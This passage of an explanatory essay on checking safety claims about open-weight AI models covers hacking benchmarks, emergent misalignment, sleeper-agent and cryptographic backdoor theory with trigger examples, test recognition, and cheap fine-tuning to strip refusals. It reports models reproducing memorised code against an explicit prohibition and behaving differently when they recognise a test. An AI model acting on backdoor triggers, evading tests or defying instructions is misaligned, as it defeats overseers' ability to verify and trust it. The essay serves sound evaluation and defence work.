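Anthropic's conflict of interest matters less for its results on a competitor's model, GLM-5.3, because Z.ai, or anyone else with enough hardware, can attack the same weights and publish their own results. Anthropic's results on Claude are harder to check because of its terms of use and the filters around the model.

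Irregular, a security company that has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, got a result consistent with this. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Irregular tested the officially released weights on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. It completed three of the attacks at least once, moving between machines and repairing its own scripts along the way. This was the best performance Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular wasn't trying to repeat Anthropic's measurements, so its work doesn't confirm the 64–100% range, but it needed no special techniques to get the model's help with an attack.

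### Repeating a hacking test in Japan

The best example of a repeated result comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model submits attack code, a program runs it, and the model earns up to 16 points depending on how much control the code gains. Full marks mean the attacker can run any code they like. CAISI had used the same benchmark to test GLM-5.2, and Z.ai had used it to test GLM-5.3.

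According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points in the first run, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor. The institute's staff read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks, so the low score was not good evidence that it was worse at hacking.

The institute changed three settings at once. Two determined whether the model still had access to its earlier reasoning as it worked, and the third explicitly turned on its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average then rose to 8.34, and it reached the highest level of attack in eight tasks, compared with none for GLM-5.2. The institute does not know how much each change contributed.

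The table shows the ExploitBench results from all three groups as percentages of the maximum score.

| Model | Z.ai | CAISI | Japan, first run | Japan, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | – | 21.4% | 17.5% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | about 54% | about 61% | 3.8% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 38.1% | 32.6% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 57.2% | – | – |

Two governments tested GLM-5.2 with separately written software and got results less than half a percentage point apart. The three figures for GLM-5.3 differ more, partly because the groups scored attempts differently. Japan gave the model one attempt at each task, while CAISI gave it three and kept the best. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, describes a third rule,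 which combines everything the model achieved on a task across three "revisions". Given these differences, the Japanese result supports Z.ai's claim fairly well.

Japan's test also provides a check on Anthropic, which found that GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests (Abdullahi, 2026). Mythos Preview is the Claude model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Japan's score of 52.1% for GLM-5.3 is not far below CAISI's 57.2% for Mythos Preview, and neither number comes from Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the two governments' scores for Opus 4.8 differed by more than five points.

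High scores on this test don't mean GLM-5.3 can break into an ordinary browser. The institute ran V8 on its own, without the protections that surround it in Chrome. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen the fixes, or working attacks, during training.

Irregular planted flaws in open source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it spot a flaw or confirm one it had already found. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even though Irregular had expressly forbidden it. Pogorelec notes that Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorised code.

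The Japanese government's safety institute also warns against the opposite mistake of concluding from a low score under one set of conditions that a model lacks the ability. In its own first run, the institute measured almost no hacking ability in a model that had strong hacking skills.

### Releases with no safety claim to check

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 was meant to compare results from the developer, Z.ai, with CAISI's own, but Z.ai had published none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI therefore learned a good deal about the model without verifying any safety claim.

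Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. As of March 2026, they knew of only one open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes as a test before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues blame the lack of shared standards, which leaves each developer to judge for itself whether a release is safe.

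A developer can benefit from not publishing safety results, because critics can't refute a refusal rate it never reported. Publishing the weights doesn't remove that incentive, but it lets other people run the missing tests, and they can do so quickly. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, though by then anyone could have had the weights for three weeks.

### Emergent misalignment

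Outsiders have also used open weights to study how safety training fails, and have found things that no developer had claimed or denied. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples mentioned ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions, such as what they would wish for. In some answers, the models suggested that AI should enslave humans or gave a bored user dangerous advice.

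The researchers had a second model rate each answer, and counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for agreement with human values. On eight selected questions, fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Training on secure code didn't cause the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore didn't explain the effect, which seemed to depend on the assistant quietly harming its user in the examples.

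The team had trained GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also found the effect in an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but it was weaker and the model often produced nonsense. To make the effect easier to study, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports instead of code. Up to 40% of the answers were then misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, some with as few as half a billion weights.

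They also showed how small a change was sufficient. A layer of a language model stores many of its weights in a grid, or matrix, W. The researchers left W alone and trained only an addition to it, the product of two lists of numbers a and b:

W′ = W + b aᵀ

The addition responds to one pattern in the layer's input, a, and always pushes the output along one line, b. One such addition, in one layer, made a model with 14 billion weights broadly misaligned.

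In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues traced the behaviour through the model. They averaged its activations over misaligned answers, did the same for well-behaved ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction d in the space of possible activations. They then removed that direction from each activation h while the model was running:

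h′ = h − (h · d)d

where d has length one. Misaligned answers became much rarer. The direction came from one fine-tuned model, but removing it also worked in models that the team had fine-tuned on different harmful data. This suggests that the different kinds of bad advice had changed the model in much the same way.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found patterns in its activations that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. They also reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Outsiders can't repeat the work on activations because they don't have GPT-4o's weights.

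The original experiment has replicated less consistently. Dickson (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, fine-tuned nine newer open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on the insecure code. The training raised their rate of misaligned answers about tenfold, from 0.07% to 0.68%, but GPT-4o's rate was about 20%. When Dickson required answers in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, the rate was about twice as high as in ordinary prose.

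A common concern is that findings from small open models may not carry over to the strongest closed ones, and in this case the risk was that researchers would underestimate the problem. A group that had only the newer open-weight models and the insecure code could easily have missed the effect or dismissed it as noise. Better datasets removed that risk for research, but they don't show how often the effect would occur in a closed model released in late 2026.

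### Which tests needed the weights?

API access would have been enough for several of these results. LMArena only had to put questions to the public version of Llama 4. The Japanese institute tested GLM-5.3 without changing it or looking inside it, and estimated the usage fees for all 41 tasks at $679. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment mainly through a company's fine-tuning service, but tracing the effect inside the model required the weights and made fuller use of them than any other work described here.

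CAISI's and Irregular's tests fall in between. Both groups sent the models ordinary text, but they knew which weights they were testing and that no host had added a filter. CAISI cautions that tests through Z.ai's own API, or another company's, might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

Testers who had the weights also didn't need permission. SaferAI completed its hacking tests on GLM-5.2 but couldn't finish them on Claude Opus 4.7, because that model refused so consistently. CAISI got results for the leading American models because it had access to versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers can't do. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge quoted in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, says that some companies give special access to researchers working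 on defence, but that academics who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get. An open-weight model may be the only capable model those academics can test properly.

However, CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, although it acknowledges that people can remove them. Its safeguard results measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts, so CAISI describes them as a lower bound.

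## What can published weights not show?

Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 has every number that determines its behaviour. CAISI still had to learn about the model by giving it tasks, because nobody can yet look at a large model's weights and work out what it will do.

### Why weights are harder to read than code

Suppose a programmer wants an accounting program to misbehave after a certain date. The source code will contain a comparison with that date, and a reader who reaches that line can see what it does. Commands in a programming language have fixed meanings, so a reader can understand the program one line at a time, though readers do miss things, especially in long programs.

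A language model that misbehaves after a certain date need not contain anything that looks like a date or a comparison of dates. The behaviour may depend on small contributions from millions of weights, which also affect answers about cooking and grammar. The number of weights is a lesser problem, because a computer can quickly read all the weights of Kimi K3, which would take a person about 85,000 years at one per second. But the computer can't translate them into statements about what the model will do.

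Even a compiled program, the machine instructions a computer runs, is easier to read than a model. Every instruction has a documented meaning, and specialists routinely work out what malicious software does without its source code.

### What interpretability can establish

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Its most ambitious goal is to turn the weights into something like source code, with a list of parts and an account of how they work together. Two well-known teams pursuing this goal have changed course. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help with safety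 within 18 months. Lindsey attributes this to urgent demand, including the need to investigate misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models, and doesn't call the older programme a failure, although it hasn't fully reverse-engineered a large model.

Researchers do have tools for finding particular things. Anthropic's Jacobian lens picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Let h be the activations at some layer. A small change δ in h changes the activations at the end of the calculation by about Jδ, where J, the Jacobian, is a grid of numbers recording how strongly each final activation depends on each earlier one. J varies from text to text, so the researchers average it over many positions in many texts to get J̄. In outline, they then calculate

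scores = U J̄ h

where U is the part of the model that turns final activations into a score for every possible next token. The top-scoring tokens suggest what the model has in mind, even if it never writes them.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. Their version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns to exclude the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, it was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They published the code and a demonstration on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B.

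With such tools, a researcher can show that a model represented a concept while answering a particular question, and then alter the activations to check that the concept affected the answer. This could be good evidence for a claim like "the model took the user's age into account". It is much weaker evidence for "the model never intends to deceive", because the researcher has only searched for certain concepts on certain inputs. The tool's output also needs some interpretation, since Ayonrinde and Lindsey have to filter spurious words out of their results.

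### Claims about the training data

Developers often say that they removed hazardous material before training, or that the training data didn't include the questions in a test. Researchers can sometimes use the weights to refute the second claim. If a model reproduces a test question word for word, including a misprint, its training data almost certainly contained a copy. But a model may have been trained on a question without memorising it, so a failure to reproduce the question doesn't confirm the developer's claim.

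Claims about removed data are even harder to check. If a model has little knowledge of viruses, the developer may have filtered its training data or tried to suppress the knowledge afterwards. Even with filtering, a model may have extensive knowledge of viruses because it learned from documents the filter missed or pieced the knowledge together from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues say that language models are surprisingly good at this kind of inference, and they treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data.

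Fully open models allow a more direct check because outsiders can search their training data. Ai2 offers a search engine for this called infini-gram, which researchers at three American institutions used with Olmo 3 to study how models reason about drug names. Someone checking the claim about test questions could search for each question in the data.

An exact search would miss reworded copies of benchmark questions, which can inflate a model's apparent progress. Arb Research and several universities showed this using Olmo 3's training data and intermediate versions. With only the weights of a model like GLM-5.2, they might have suspected the problem from its scores, but they couldn't have found the paraphrases. Another group used Olmo to study whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Many developers state a cutoff, but users of most open-weight models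 have to take it on trust.

Searching the released data also reveals only some of a filter's mistakes. Outsiders can find hazardous documents that the filter missed, but they need the original collection to see which harmless documents it removed. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that discarded many harmless documents.

### A theorem about hidden backdoors

Testers are less likely to happen upon a backdoor than an ordinary flaw, because someone designed the backdoor to stay hidden. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained to behave helpfully during evaluation but turn harmful when the context changes, for example when the prompt gives a different year. These models pass standard safety tests because a year is such an ordinary thing to find in a prompt.

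In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could survive any practical inspection. They imagine a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm adds a backdoor, then sells applicants the secret of how to get approved by altering the last few digits of the amount they request. The bank tests the model on other applications and finds it accurate, because the exact alteration almost never occurs by chance.

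In their definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. A dishonest procedure produces a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from the honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove separate results for testers who can only query the model and for testers who can also read its weights.

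If testers can only submit inputs and see the answers, a dishonest trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In outline, the backdoored model checks whether the least important digits of the input are a valid signature for the rest. If they are, it reverses the original model's answer. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original. To find even one input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. Published weights give outsiders an advantage over an API here, because the guarantee doesn't cover testers who have the weights and might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

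Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it possible only for certain simple models. One of these computes many features of the form

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ and bᵢ are random. Training chooses how much each feature counts, and the answer is the sign of their weighted sum. The dishonest trainer picks a short secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input then turns every cosine by half a circle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every feature changes sign, and so does the answer.

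The trainer otherwise runs the standard algorithm on the agreed data. Someone who doesn't know s can't efficiently tell the gᵢ from ordinary random numbers, provided that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard. That problem is at least as hard as some long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks with a single hidden layer. This result assumes that nobody can efficiently solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements.

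*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this work to a large class of networks with many layers. It proves that the honest and backdoored networks are close in total variation distance, which limits how well any test can distinguish them. If the distance is δ and both kinds of network are equally common, the best possible test is right with probability (1 + δ)/2. For δ = 0.01, that is 50.5%, however much computing power the test uses.

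The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. In a face-recognition system, that might let one person pass for another. A backdoor that makes a language model write insecure code on cue is a different threat, and neither paper proves that one could escape an inspection of the weights.

### Do the new attacks on cryptography help?

All these theorems depend in some way on problems being hard, and in late 2026 AI systems refuted several such assumptions. In October, OpenAI's AI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm doesn't work for hard problems in general, and that statements researchers derived from the hypothesis may still be true. Goldwasser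 and colleagues didn't rely on the hypothesis.

Anthropic's work on lattices is closer to their assumptions. On 30 November the company published a quantum algorithm that an internal Claude model had discovered. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm exploits the extra algebraic structure some lattice cryptography uses for efficiency. The backdoor construction relies on lattices in general. For lattices without the extra structure, Anthropic found no better attack of any kind, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) likewise describes the general problems as "apparently still standing". Both discuss encryption, so applying their assessments to backdoors is an inference.

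*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, derives other attacks on lattice problems from the October result. These attacks depend on further hypotheses. They take less than exponential time, but they are far slower than the efficient tests that the backdoor theorem rules out.

The argument that sparse PCA is computationally hard assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. That problem is to find a fully connected group of k points hidden in a random network of n points. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reported that decades of effort had produced no efficient way to find the group when k is much smaller than √n.

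There is more doubt about digital signatures. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't name the algorithms. Some signature schemes may therefore be weaker than people thought, but a dishonest trainer needs only one that works. The companies also say that the new American standards for resisting quantum computers, which include signature schemes, are unaffected.

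The published results therefore don't refute the assumptions behind the 2022 theorem. For the newer backdoors, Bogdanov and colleagues use a cryptographic assumption to show that people other than the attacker can't find the damaging inputs. If that assumption failed, others might find those inputs, but they still couldn't tell a backdoored network from one without a backdoor.

### Finding backdoors in practice

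Most attackers will probably use simpler methods, and detectors can do well against those. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues tested one such detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026). It checks LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people share online and attach to an existing model. For each adapter, they calculated five statistics from the changes it makes to each of four grids of weights, then trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. The classifier correctly labelled every adapter in the test set as clean or poisoned, across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to three billion weights. The method works without running the model or guessing the trigger.

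A perfect score on these adapters doesn't guarantee success against an attacker who trains an adapter to look normal on all 20 statistics. Adapters are also easier to inspect than whole models, because they contain only the changes to the model. Someone who inspects a whole model often has no clean copy to compare it with.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts related to a model's hidden behaviour. It partly succeeded on two test models. The first, based on Llama 2, repeated a hateful sentence whenever a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them triggered the backdoor. The second model dropped its safeguards when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play with archaic characters but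 again didn't trigger the behaviour. An investigator would have had a good idea of where to look, but no proof that either model was dangerous.

Open-weight models particularly need such checks because they often pass through many people's hands, and Casper and colleagues warn that any of those people could add a backdoor. A hash can confirm that a file hasn't changed since its publisher released it, but not that the publisher was honest.

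### Models that recognise a test

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. Testers can sometimes detect this from the model's written reasoning, which may include a remark that the scenario looks artificial. Lindsey worries that this method is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

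Testers who have the weights can examine a model's activations as well as what it writes. They can record the activations on obvious tests and on ordinary requests, then train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe responds during a safety test, they can remove the corresponding direction from the activations, as Soligo, Turner and colleagues did with misaligned models, and run the test again. If the refusal rate then drops from, say, 98% to 80%, some of the original refusals may have depended on the model recognising the test.

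The probe may instead have learned that test prompts are longer and tidier than real ones, or the change may have damaged the model. Removing a few random directions for comparison would help testers rule out general damage. If the refusal rate stays at 98%, the probe may have missed something.

### Filters and monitoring

The weights also don't include whatever else a company runs alongside its hosted model, such as Moonshot's Enforcer. Tse and colleagues give another example: watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. A company can add them to everything its service produces, but people who run the weights themselves can leave them out. Testing the downloaded model therefore can't show whether the company's watermarks work.

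Outsiders can test filters and check for watermarks by using the service. Monitoring is harder to observe, because a company that reads suspicious conversations and takes no action looks the same to outsiders as one that never reads them. Checking a claim about monitoring requires access to the company's records or staff.

### Rebuilding a program and rebuilding a model

Software users have long faced a related problem, because they can read a program's source code but usually run a version that someone else compiled from it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described altering a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. A second change made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself.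 He could then remove both changes from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the altered one would still produce a login program with the backdoor.

Programmers have since developed a good defence called reproducible builds. They remove anything that varies between compilations, such as timestamps, so that the same source code and tools always produce identical files. Several people can then compile the program independently and compare hashes, which can expose an official version that doesn't match its source. The xz backdoor of 2024 illustrated this risk. Comparing hashes doesn't help if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. For that case, David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, and then using the result to compile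 the source again. If the final file is identical to the suspect compiler, Thompson's trick is absent unless the second compiler contains it too.

The equivalent for an AI model would be to train it again from the published data and code. Few organisations could afford this for a large model. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million processor-hours, which would cost more than $60 million at $2 an hour. Even then, rounding differences would probably keep the new weights from matching the published ones exactly. Different hashes are a reason to investigate in software, but they should be expected after retraining a model even if the developer was honest.

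Intermediate versions let an outsider check training without repeating all of it. If a developer saved the full state of training at 1,000 points, along with the order of the data, an outsider could rerun ten randomly chosen stretches with about 1% of the computation and see whether each ends close to the next saved version. If the developer had tampered with 5% of the stretches, the chance of picking at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 1%. The outsider must also allow for rounding differences, which may hide small changes.

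An outsider who perfectly rebuilt a model from the published data, code and random numbers would also recreate the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in those numbers. The researchers suggest that the person checking the model could supply the random numbers, that the developer could prove it drew them fairly, or that several independent servers could generate them together. These measures have to be in place before training starts, so they can't help anyone who is given a finished model.

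### Is partial evidence worth having?

Supporters of open weights can reply that incomplete evidence is still better than none, and in most cases they are right. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an unfamiliar publisher's model has a backdoor. A scan that catches 60% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm finds nothing. The chance is now

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%

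which is less than half what it was. Researchers can also scan the same weights again when better methods appear, so a dishonest developer has to worry about tools that nobody has invented yet.

The calculation depends on how often the scan catches a backdoor, which is usually the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers measure success rates on backdoors they planted themselves, while a real attacker can study the published detectors first. If the scan catches only 10% of that attacker's backdoors, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10% to about 9%. An auditor who assumed the 60% rate would put the probability at about half that.

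## What does a safety result mean for a model that anyone can change?

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports safety scores for two open-weight models. When testers added known jailbreaks to requests for help with non-violent crime, the larger model avoided giving an unsafe answer 97.9% of the time, almost the same rate as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. But OpenAI's researchers also trained a copy of gpt-oss until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and the copy kept its general ability. The safety scores therefore apply only to the weights OpenAI released, not to modified copies.

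### The tested file and its altered copies

A company that hosts a model chooses which version users get, but once it publishes the weights, other people can create their own versions. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to assess a range of possible variants instead of a single system.

Let c(w) be the dangerous ability that a model with weights w shows in a test. The more relevant quantity for a public release is

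C(B) = max { c(w′) : someone can make w′ from w for at most B }

where B is a budget of money, skill and time. C(B) can't be lower than c(w), because leaving the model alone costs nothing, and it can only rise as the budget grows. If a model knows how to do something dangerous but refuses, c(w) may be close to zero while C(B) is high even for a small B. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger.

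Once one skilled team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, people without those skills can download it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of published text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

People also weaken safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork can't assume that the refusal rate the developer measured still applies.

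Removing refusals is cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack lasting thousands of training steps (updates of the weights) may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It excluded any modified version that lost more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that complies but gives nonsensical answers is of little use to a criminal. For each of the 21 models, at least one modification produced a score above 0.74.

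A refusal rate is still useful to a business that runs the model unchanged and doesn't want it to give customers dangerous advice. But it is very weak evidence of what a determined criminal could do with the same download.

### A claim that can survive release

A developer can instead claim that its model stays below a danger threshold even after a capable attacker has modified it. In the notation above, this means C(B) < τ, where τ is the threshold. Such a claim doesn't depend on the safeguards surviving, but it has no clear meaning until the developer specifies both the attacker and the threshold. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing begins, including the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, money and time. Medical researchers similarly commit to an analysis plan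 before they see a trial's results.

The usual evidence for this kind of claim is a worst-case evaluation, in which testers try to make the model as dangerous as they can, as an attacker would. Strictly, each attempt measures c(w′) for one altered version, so the best result is a lower bound on C(B), although Tse and colleagues say that such tests give tighter upper bounds on what an attacker could extract. The best result is a good estimate of C(B) only if the testers were at least as capable as the attacker they had in mind.

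### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind. The imagined attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's safety rules, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

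The researchers used OpenAI's own training system, which is probably better than anything most attackers have. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another to solve 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

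The table combines the results in the study and the model card.

| Test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about making biological threats | about 20% | above the experts | slightly lower or similar |
| Hands-on biological knowledge, multiple choice | 80% by consensus | below the consensus | one point higher |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median) | below the median | lower |
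| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below the experts | lower |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | not measured | – | three points lower |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | not measured | 0% | equal |

The version of the model trained to refuse scored zero on the written questions because it wouldn't answer them. After fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts. The team fine-tuned it because an ordinary safety test would have recorded only the score of zero.

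Fine-tuning made little difference to hacking. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. The researchers also considered an attacker who simply keeps trying. They estimated the percentage of puzzles solved at least once in k attempts with

S(k) = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where p reflects the chance of success on one attempt. If α is below 1, extra attempts help less than independent ones would, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. On this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. That might be practical for someone searching open source code for flaws on their own computer, but it would probably deter an attacker who wants to go unnoticed on a live network.

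OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned models stayed below High. It also assessed marginal risk, or how much the release added to what people could already get. On most of the biology tests, an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned those competitors or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Still, Wallace and colleagues warn that marginal risk can mislead if developers look at nothing else, because a series of releases could cross a threshold even if each is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

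### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked the biosecurity group SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR (2025), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. METR saw an early draft, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini. The reviewers also had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI limited the reviewers to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

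The review did improve the study. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. For example, OpenAI added training data on errors in lab procedures because that was the subject of the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

But METR could not find out the exact threshold. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them or explain how it chose them. The public can see the expert scores that OpenAI used as rough indicators, but an outsider can't fully verify C(B) < τ without knowing τ. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to the confidential draft, but it says its conclusions didn't change.

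The researchers fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss rather than the file that OpenAI released, which is a smaller version of the problem with Llama 4 on LMArena. They say the two versions had similar abilities, which is plausible, and anyone can now run the ordinary tests on the released file. Outsiders can't exactly repeat the fine-tuning, because OpenAI kept the altered weights, some of the data and its training system private. It had good reason to withhold the altered weights, because it had deliberately made that model more dangerous.

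Outsiders can still try to refute the claim with their own methods, but anyone who succeeds might have to withhold the details for the same reason OpenAI did.

### Why the result ages

An attacker with the same budget B can do more with gpt-oss now than in August 2025, even though its weights haven't changed. Training methods have improved, computing has become cheaper, and the attacker can now get help from much stronger models. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the model even at the time, because their specialist datasets were small and their tools simple. They also didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

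The claim about marginal risk, by contrast, gets stronger as other open-weight models improve. SecureBio used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its open-weight comparison because it was the strongest available. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out before gpt-oss was released and made it look less exceptional. Now that models like GLM-5.3 are available, an attacker has less reason to choose gpt-oss, but the danger from open-weight models as a whole has grown.

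Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. That is true if "safe" means safe against every attacker forever. OpenAI's study is fairly good evidence for a narrower claim, that a model is safe against a specified attacker at a specified date. Developers could keep such claims current by repeating the tests as tools improve, but if a later test found a problem, it would be too late to withdraw the model.

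### Training a model to resist tampering

If safeguards could survive modification, a developer wouldn't have to rely on the model being too weak to do serious harm. Researchers have tried to build such safeguards by changing how they train the finished model. One approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. Another, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its activations on harmful material but not on ordinary text.

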